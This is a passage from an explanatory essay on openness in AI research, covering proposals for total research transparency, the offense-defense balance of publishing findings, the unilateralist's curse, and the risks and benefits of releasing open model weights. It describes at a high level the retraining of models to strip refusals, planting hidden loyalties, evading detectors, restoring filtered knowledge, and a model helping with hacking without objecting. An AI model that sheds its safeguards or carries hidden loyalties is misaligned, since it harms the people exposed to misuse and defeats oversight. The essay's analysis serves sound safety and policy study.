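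Participants in the same discussion also considered whether code and data are the best things to examine. The group considers them easier to audit than weights, which it describes as an uninterpretable pile of numbers. One commenter would choose the weights today, because researchers have more techniques that work with weights alone than with code and data alone. Another thought that weights would become more important as companies devote more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, since the code and data reveal little about how a model will apply what it learns to new situations. The first commenter thought that neither side should be confident, which seems right. The plan might allow some tests of both kinds, since outsiders could experiment on models inside the research datacentres. The plan would make it riskier for a company to try to give a model a hidden loyalty, because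 many employees, monitors and strangers could come across traces of it, but it could not guarantee that nobody had succeeded.

### Leaks to secret projects

A secret AI project could also use the published research. The group proposes to limit this risk by controlling chips, since an algorithm is of limited use without the hardware to run it. In its modelling, as quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group assumes that a secret project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the agreement. It estimates a chance of around 10% that such a project would match top human experts before 2040 without being caught.

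*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, calls the transparency a great goal if governments can suppress secret projects. The reviewer had become more nervous about whether they can, because the argument depends on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much computing power such a project would need. A published discovery could make those guesses wrong by letting a small project do more with few chips. Commenters also worried that someone might use a new technique to improve already downloaded open-weight models without a large datacentre.

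One of them wanted the opposite policy. Only researchers with a security clearance would learn advanced methods, spreading them would be a serious crime, and American and Chinese researchers would work in each other's laboratories. A member of the group answered that this would make it harder for the public to judge risks, though he was open to it if it gained enough political support. Another participant pointed out that if both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, keeping it from the public would not stop either government from running it secretly.

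The group estimates a chance of about 50% that the agreement dissolves or weakens badly before 2040, which is much higher than its estimate that a secret project would succeed. Anything published by then would remain public. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that the collapse would be especially dangerous because the plan holds back software while chips multiply. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so laboratories freed from the agreement could advance much faster than they can today. Davidson's objection concerns the chips, but publication would add to the danger because many more competitors would have good algorithms when the agreement ended. The group responds that the United States and China could destroy each other's chips if the agreement broke down.

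### Safety theater

The group concedes that publishing everything could encourage what it calls "safety theater". Research that shows a model misbehaving can embarrass the company that made it. If the company cannot keep the results private, it may avoid that research and concentrate on work that makes it look careful. Filtered transparency reduces this temptation, because only auditors and other companies would see the results.

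The proposal contains a partial remedy, although the group does not present it as one. If outsiders can buy computing time, they can themselves run tests that might embarrass a laboratory. They are less likely to replace the informal work employees do when they suspect a problem and want to look into it before telling anyone. Under the proposal, that work would be visible from the start, so an employee might decide not to begin it.

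### Who would lose

The leading companies would lose much of their most valuable property. The group accepts that its policies would cut their profits dramatically in the short run, and expects the companies and large parts of the US government to object. Cotra points out that the United States would also have to give up much of its lead over China. 1a3orn estimates that lead at perhaps eight months in model quality, and doubts that China is worried enough about it to accept such an invasive agreement.

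The group sees the loss of that lead as partly a benefit, because more companies in more countries would have frontier AI and no single one could dominate. Krier thinks the plan only moves power from companies to governments, since it requires a system for monitoring and restricting datacentres. The group replied that the US government can already see what happens in American datacentres if it wants to, and that publication would let everyone else see it too.

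This reply covers research better than everyday use. 1a3orn notes in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan guarantees deletion of users' conversations only on hardware equal to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, but allows up to a million times as much computing, or 100 billion chips' worth, without that guarantee. Governments could therefore read most of what people ask AIs to do. The group responded that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, so public research does not seem to require surveillance on this scale.

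Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who did not agree with everything in the plan but loved its push for more transparency and wider access. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, described verification and very strong transparency as the core of the plan, enough by themselves to "go pretty far". But another author wrote, in the discussion of Krier's critique, that total research transparency was not essential to the plan and that weaker versions would also fit.

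Cotra expects governments will most likely have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. She is especially hopeful about embedded evaluators, who work inside a laboratory with access to its internal systems. They could examine much of what METR's questionnaires missed. But the public would still have to rely on the evaluators' judgement, and Cotra warns that anything short of total research transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.

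## How a published finding helps attackers and defenders

Total research transparency would give a new training method to fraudsters and hostile governments as quickly as to the people who defend against them. A laboratory does the same on a smaller scale whenever it publishes a paper with a harmful use. People who favour secrecy expect attackers to gain more from such a paper, while many who favour openness expect defenders to. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine which group gains more in a given case.

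They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out accidents, military instability and all the good that research does besides preventing harm. A paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders might still be worth publishing if it also leads to better medicines.

### What attackers gain

An attacker who would have had the knowledge anyway gains nothing from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". The attacker might make the discovery independently or learn it from other attackers, and supporters of openness often argue that secrecy is pointless because one of these is so likely. Shevlane and Dafoe think this argument focuses too much on the most capable attackers. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may employ good AI researchers, but most fraudsters do not. Many groups could also rebuild a model from a published description, but few outside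 the research community could have come up with the idea themselves.

They reject the related argument that another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasoned this way, they could all publish something that each of them thought harmful. In their view, researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This rule is sensible for a field that can agree on a policy, but it is harder on a single laboratory whose rivals ignore it, because that laboratory gives up the credit for its work and may prevent very little harm.

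Attackers must also be able to understand and use what they read. Some publications contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Research meant for defence can help attackers too, since they may learn how to avoid a detection system by studying its design.

The attackers who gain most from a published finding are skilled enough to apply it but not skilled enough to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range a "Goldilocks zone". Its size depends on what the researchers publish. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had will help even very capable attackers. Code matters more to less capable attackers, because an expert could write it from the paper. Model weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train the model.

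Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, places disclosures on a scale from a bare idea to a finished product, with detailed papers, training data, trained models and source code in between. The less a researcher shares, the more expertise an attacker needs. But Hagendorff saw a trend towards "deskilling", in which other people turn difficult research into simple tools, so a laboratory that publishes only a paper cannot count on the method staying hard to use.

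### What defenders gain

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. A warning is redundant if a technology has only one obvious harmful use, but learning about a particular weakness can be valuable if a system has thousands of hidden ones. Shevlane and Dafoe think that when the defenders are large technology companies with many researchers, they are often the most likely to have made the discovery without help.

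The benefit of publication depends on how many people will work on a solution once they know about the problem. Swire, a legal scholar whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, argued that public software code attracts programmers who find and repair its faults. An army, by contrast, has little to learn from outsiders about its minefields, so it does not publish maps of them.

More effort on defence helps only if a solution exists. A superficial fault is easier to remove than one in a system's basic design, and some attacks overwhelm any defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge, which would help a country build a bomb but would not help its neighbour build a better bunker.

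Finally, the solution has to reach everyone at risk. A company can protect every visitor to its website with one change, but locks have to be replaced building by building. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how to make a master key for a building from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that the only complete remedy was to replace the system with one that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. People in computer security expect a warning to lead to a repair, but the locksmiths knew that few of their customers would pay for one.

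### A flaw in software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular web browser. Attackers could well find it too, because software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. If the researcher publishes working attack code, people with very little skill can use it. But the browser's maker can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and most computers install it automatically. Researchers therefore tend to warn the maker first and publish later, which gives defenders a head start. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reasonable argument for disclosure. The argument is weaker for old devices that no longer receive updates.

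AI complicates the argument because both attackers and defenders can use a model to search for flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare a public release, in which the attacker and the defender get a new model at the same time, with a "pre-release", in which the defender gets it first and the attacker has only the previous generation. It covers several releases, including the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, and finds that the outcome depends on how much the new model improves on the old one, not on its absolute capability. This makes sense, since a head start helps the defender little if the attacker's older model can find the same flaws.

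The calculation allows for uncertainty by repeating each comparison with 150 different sets of assumptions, but it is a model of a decision, not a record of attacks. It also concerns the release of a tool, whereas the older debate concerned the announcement of a particular flaw. AI could shorten both the time an attacker needs to turn a published flaw into an attack and the time a company needs to write, test and distribute a patch. Announcing a flaw becomes more dangerous if the attacker's time shrinks faster than the company's. Faster programming alone might not keep defenders ahead, because a company may still need to test a patch on many kinds of machine and wait for customers to install it.

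### A method for generating deceptive text

AI researchers borrowed much of their thinking about disclosure from computer security. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it described the policy as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics of the policy also compared AI to computer security, but to argue for more openness. Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison misled both sides, because many uses of AI exploit how people live and work together, which is much harder to fix than software.

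Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate the voice of a company's chief executive over the telephone. The trick exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no one can fix and few people would want to give up. Machine-written text creates a similar problem. Researchers can warn the public that an article or a review may be fake, but checking everything is tiring, and people who become more suspicious may also stop believing true reports.

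In 2019, a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat and develop protections. They published the code, at first gave the larger weights only to researchers who asked, and released them to everyone several months later. They argued that malicious people could easily build their own model, that defenders needed to understand the attack, and that secrecy was a poor form of security.

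The argument about defenders was the strongest, because a model that writes fake articles can also learn to recognise them. But when Grover's developers used its detector to discard the fake articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was first trained on many articles like them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way, which gave the developers a reason to keep the detector private even if they published the generator.

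A detector that works in a laboratory may be impractical outside it. To catch an imitation of an executive's voice, a telephone company might have to monitor ordinary calls, pay for a lot of computing and interrupt genuine conversations. Perhaps nobody would be willing to do this, even if the detector were accurate.

In 2019, a well-funded state attacker might have been able to build its own model, but a small group of fraudsters probably could not. The fraudsters soon had no need to, because Ai2 put Grover on a website where, as Hagendorff noted, anyone could generate a fake article on any topic. Today chatbots write fluent text for anyone who asks, so a paper on a generator of Grover's quality would give a propagandist almost nothing new. A judgement about which attackers would have the knowledge anyway can become outdated within a few years.

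*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) considers a norm of restricted release as a way to hinder propagandists, but the benefit depends on open-source developers not having comparable models. Such a norm could also concentrate know-how in fewer hands and leave some defenders worse prepared.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples and did not count actual attacks. Their conclusion is most convincing for fraud, impersonation and propaganda, which exploit human habits, and less convincing for AI that attacks software, because defenders can still write a patch. They also advise researchers to judge a whole line of work instead of a single paper. For example, some people thought GPT-2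 was harmless because its text was hard to steer, but later models, including Grover, soon reduced that problem.

### A drug-discovery program that designed poisons

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described how a company that uses AI to discover drugs explored how others could misuse its technology, after it was invited to speak on the subject at an arms control conference. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's researchers took a program that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it favour them. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and others that appeared to be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them and published the result as a warning, without the operational details.

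The review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a program for designing medicines. Since nobody tested the new molecules, the experiment did not show that they were as poisonous as the program predicted.

An attacker with experience of such programs could probably have thought of the same change, so the paper would have added little for them. It may have told others that the change was possible, which is the kind of idea hazard Bostrom described. The computing part also requires less skill than it used to. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* observes that machine learning in chemistry is increasingly open to anyone with a computer and a basic knowledge of coding. But an attacker with a list of molecules would still have to make the substance, or find a company willing to make it, and then use it without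 being caught or killed.

Some critics thought attackers would not bother using AI to invent chemical weapons. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the prospect an "unreasonable spectre", since the world already has enough such weapons. This is the argument that attackers do not need research papers, and it has some force here because a person who can make and handle a nerve agent can choose a known one. It is weaker if a new substance would not be on lists of controlled chemicals.

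For defenders, the paper was useful mainly as a warning. The researchers admitted that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them, despite decades of work in the field. Other drug companies had probably not considered it either, and would have been unprepared if the finding had been kept secret. The paper recommended steps such as ethical training for students, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and structured access to models. It also warned that companies that make chemicals to order face few checks. Regulators could improve those checks without persuading millions of people to change their habits, so a solution might spread more easily than one for deceptive text.

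None of these steps required publishing the list of molecules or the exact method, so withholding them did little to hinder defenders and made the work somewhat harder for an attacker to repeat. It also prevented outsiders from fully checking the result, but the warning would hold even if some molecules were less toxic than predicted.

### When any one group can publish

Urbina and colleagues could decide what to withhold, but often several groups have the same dangerous result, and any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that publication is then too likely, even if every group cares only about the common good.

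"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The decision rests with the most optimistic member, who is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

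In their mathematical model, each group estimates the value of publishing. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the group publishes if the result is positive. Suppose the true value is negative, so that nobody should publish. If each of N groups has a chance p of wrongly judging publication to be worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

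1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty groups, it is about 88%. This can happen even if no group is reckless or biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), proves that the chance approaches certainty as the number of groups grows, unless the result is so harmful that no group could make a mistake large enough to publish it.

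Members of real groups do not judge independently. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so they may share the same blind spots. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates shared errors by giving each adviser's judgement a part common to all advisers and a part of its own. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, they are all wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between their judgements, they are all wrong on about 1.5% of questions.

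The same statistical model, applied to the ten groups, gives the figures below. A majority means at least six groups.

| Correlation between the groups' judgements | Chance that at least one group wrongly favours publication | Chance that a majority wrongly favours it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 65% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 4% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 10% |

Correlation between the groups' judgments weakens the curse, because ten groups that think alike are less likely to include one that disagrees. It also makes a vote less useful, because a majority vote almost eliminates the danger when groups judge independently, but groups that share most of their assumptions tend to make the same mistake. In the table, a vote still helps unless the correlation is perfect, and Bostrom and colleagues note in the working paper that majority voting can tolerate some correlation.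 A laboratory that consults only people with the same training as its own staff should be less reassured by their agreement.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to counter the curse. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding, although this is awkward when the evidence is itself the dangerous secret. If they cannot communicate, each can assume that its estimate is the most optimistic and require a higher estimated benefit before acting. For example, when both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, two groups should each publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. Finally, the groups can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote.

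If ten groups all had to consent to publication, the most pessimistic group would decide, and a useful warning might never reach the people who need it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, with too little published instead of too much.

They also raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that many people who defied their colleagues now look right. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, even though most officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, treats this record as a reason to welcome independent action. Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that the curse does not affect every kind of agent, since people who know about it can correct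 for it.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They add that past scholars were often too deferential, so encouraging them to act independently may have helped, whereas modern science rewards originality and publishing first. Those rewards are strong in AI. A laboratory can usually publish a secret finding later, but it cannot take back a published one. This is a reason to wait when the possible harm is severe. Attackers may find the same weakness in the meantime, so the laboratory should use the delay to tell the people who can fix it.

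## Releasing model weights

A laboratory that releases a model's weights gives others the finished model, while readers of a published paper still need chips, data and skilled staff to build one from its ideas. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models, which were free to download, would have cost about $6 million at the rental prices of early 2024.

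The laboratory also loses control of a model once someone downloads it, and that person can train it further to remove the refusals the laboratory built in. Refusals barely slowed the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) when it tested two leading open-weight models for hacking ability, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026).

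A laboratory that releases a model's weights cannot see what people do with the model. A company that notices someone misusing its online chatbot can close the account, but it cannot see how someone uses a copy on their own computer. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies that host open models for others know which models they are running, so developers could work with them to monitor some uses. That would not cover people who run the model on their own machines.

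The release is also irreversible, because once the public can download a model, nobody can withdraw every copy (International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition, quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A laboratory that later finds its model more dangerous than it thought can close its own download page, whereas the developer of a closed model can add a filter or switch the model off. An open-weight model therefore needs more thorough testing before release.

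### The marginal-risk test

People could already use a search engine, older software or a closed model with weak safeguards to do much of what an open model can do. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what those tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues, some of whom worked for organisations that release or promote open models, proposed six steps for estimating it. The table shows how they applied the steps in February 2024 to one threat, the use of a model to find software flaws automatically.

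| Step | Answer for automated flaw-finding in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Name the threat and the attackers | Lone hackers, small groups and states look for flaws they can exploit |
| Describe the risk without open models | Skilled attackers already use automated tools, some of them free. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them |
| Describe the existing defences | Organisations layer their protections, search their own software first and pay outsiders who report flaws |
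| Look for evidence of added risk | Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. Monitoring a closed model might not help much, because security staff make the same requests as criminals |
| Consider new defences | Models also help defenders to test code and analyse malware, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep their better access to the best tools and use them, and improving models do not upset the balance |

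The 2024 paper "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology. It concluded that this risk was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users had adapted open image models to depict particular individuals, many of these models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

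Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They concluded that those studies had not, by themselves, shown that open models increase the risk, but added that this did not make the studies wrong.

The test does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Its baseline also moves, because each open release adds to what people can already do. If ten models each scored three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, the total rise would be 30 points, but no single release would look like a large step. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, because other people keep modifying the model. It also finds that most evaluations still do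 not systematically compare models with existing tools.

The 2024 conclusion about flaw-finding may no longer hold, because it relied on the assumption that better models would not change the balance. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. An open model with the same ability would need a new assessment.

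### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing an open-weight model, laboratories had usually reported how often it refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are little guide to what the model can do once someone has removed the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it, then tested the result.

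The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training system, which few attackers could match. One version of the model almost entirely stopped refusing requests and kept its general abilities. They trained another on biology tasks with a web browser, and a third on puzzles from hacking competitions.

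They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the biology version with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from China.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Some open model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's biology tests, but gpt-oss was clearly ahead on a new test built from unpublished laboratory procedures.

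Retraining gpt-oss made little difference to its hacking ability. The model often failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. In simulated networks requiring a long series of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public code in private might manage that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

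OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered in deciding whether to release the model. The first was whether attackers could raise the model's capabilities to the High level, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology. OpenAI thought it would not, because similar models were already available.

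The comparison with other open models probably exaggerated the marginal risk, since OpenAI retrained only its own model. But the study may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple tools, and they did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so they cannot show whether a novice could make a weapon. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

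Open models have improved a great deal since then. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of general ability, on which gpt-oss scored about 141 and o3 about 147. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored about 152. The margins of error for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap, and the index does not measure dangerous knowledge. Still, the best open models have probably passed o3, the closed model that OpenAI used as a safe point of comparison.

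### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If people who download a model can train it to stop refusing requests, a laboratory may do better to leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. The halving had no clear effect, since Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data OpenAI had not halved.

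O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, filtered more strictly and tested the result more thoroughly. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program searched every document for words such as "pathogen", and the strictest filter dropped any document with two or more of them, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A less strict version used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

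The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer was enough to score 46% on the original set, so the team removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. On a harder version, where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

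The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer, but the filtered models remained resistant throughout. Training on unrelated text, which quickly undid another safeguard, did not restore the knowledge either.

This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. The attacker in OpenAI's study, with at least a million dollars to spend, could afford on the order of 10,000 times as much computing time. The experiment shows that filtering makes a cheap attack much harder, but not how well the models would resist an expensive one.

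Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model answered well when given a summary of the relevant research. A safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of such text helped, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. The researchers note that the model's help may be limited, because a person who can find a document can also read it. This is less reassuring if the person cannot understand the document without help.

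In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) strengthened these results by actively suppressing medical knowledge while training a model on filtered data. Compared with filtering alone, this meant attackers needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring the model to the level of an unfiltered one. The model had only a billion weights, so the method may work less well on larger models, although the trade-off improved as model size increased.

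*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on filtered pictures still produced unsafe images in 13% to 23% of outputs, and that further training on exclusively safe pictures made every model less safe. Perhaps a generator can assemble an unsafe image from harmless parts more easily than a language model can work out an obscure fact about a virus. Whatever the reason, a laboratory should not assume that filtering will work for other dangers because it worked for biology.

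Filtering also removes knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that information with both good and bad uses is hard to filter, but argues that filtering is safer than relying on current safeguards that are added later. It suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. That would work for a closed model, but if trusted users received the weights, any of them could leak the complete version.

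### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that an open model matches and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with its index, and AISI with hacking tests. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a broader estimate from outside data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

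| Source | What the models did | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture | About 7 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | Outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |

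AISI's latest range comes mainly from GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

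These figures could make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the real lag would be closer to eight months. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and exaggerate the gap.

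The lag can also grow again when closed models jump ahead. AISI cautions that its July result does not predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking tasks and helped with attacks without objecting, but it remained far behind the leading American models.

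A short lag between closed models and equally capable open ones weakens the case for withholding a model. If an equally capable open model will appear in four months anyway, keeping the weights private delays attackers by only four months. This argument is weaker for the laboratory with the best open model, because its own releases determine how long the lag is. It also resembles the claim that someone else will soon publish the same paper, which Shevlane and Dafoe rejected because every laboratory could make the same argument.

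The lag between closed models and their open equivalents gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, software makers and hospitals can use them to find weaknesses in their own systems, and the laboratories that built them can watch for misuse. If the lag shrinks from eight months to four, defenders lose half that time. A laboratory could have good reason to withhold a model's weights for a few months even if it expects an open equivalent, as long as defenders can use the model in the meantime.

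At list prices, AISI's longest hacking runs cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a slightly weaker but much cheaper model can afford many more attempts, and so can a small company checking its own software.

### The benefits claimed for open weights

Independent research is one of the strongest arguments for releasing weights. Scientists can examine a released model's inner workings and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues add that built-in safeguards can hinder legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online, including their insults. They acknowledge that some research also needs the training data, which fully open models such as Olmo provide.

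Hospitals and banks hold confidential records, so they benefit particularly from the privacy of running a model on their own computers. They can also adapt the model to their own files and, as AISI notes, rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw.

Supporters of open weights argue that they increase competition because firms that cannot afford to train a model can still build products on one. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies that found open models 70% to 90% cheaper to use than closed models of similar ability. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, fear that without open models a few companies will dominate AI as they came to dominate the internet. They oppose broad export controls, licensing requirements and liability for developers of open models, and want governments to get better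 at monitoring marginal risks. Open weights do less to weaken chipmakers, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they would reduce concentration in the chip market at all.

Open weights also give countries only partial technological independence. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it if a foreign company cuts off access, and local developers can adapt it to languages that the original developer neglected. But the government still needs chips, usually from abroad, and the weights don't give it the ability to build the next model, so it depends on someone else to release one.

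### How bond markets reacted to releases

Björkegren looked for signs that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. He examined 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. For each, he tracked yields on US government bonds (the annual return investors get at the current price) from 15 trading days before the release to 15 days after.

Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference between the two was 0.27 to 0.30 points, and chance alone would produce one this large less than 1% of the time. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in some checks Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general trend. Differences in the models' performance, distance from the frontier or country of origin did not explain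 the pattern.

Economic theory offers several explanations. Long-term interest rates should rise if people expect much faster growth, because they have less need to save. They should also rise if people expect a catastrophe, because savings would be worthless. Another possibility is that companies borrow more after an open release because they can build on the model themselves. The bond data cannot distinguish among these explanations, so they do not show whether investors consider open models good or bad. The result also depends on the assumption that laboratories do not time open and closed releases around different economic news.

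### The choices of OpenAI and Meta

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. It released the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, and released GPT-2 in stages because it feared people might use it for influence campaigns. From GPT-3 onwards, it kept its training methods and the weights of its main models secret. Björkegren notes that some observers attributed the secrecy to commercial motives, because it began when the models became useful enough to sell.

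OpenAI returned to releasing language model weights with gpt-oss, and justified the decision by saying that the marginal risk was low. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model that scored 150 on Epoch AI's index against 141 for gpt-oss, and kept its weights private. The company can gain users and goodwill from the weaker model while continuing to charge for the stronger one.

Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 with public code and training details, but gave the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Someone leaked them within about a week. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, but that July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. By 2024 it was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models. The licence kept Meta's largest rivals from using the models freely, which suggests that Meta wanted wide adoption without helping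 its main competitors.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as an online service but did not publish the weights. The model scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as closed models released two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, open models' lag behind closed ones on that index would have fallen to about two months. One closed model does not show that Meta has given up on open weights.

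## How openness changes a race between developers

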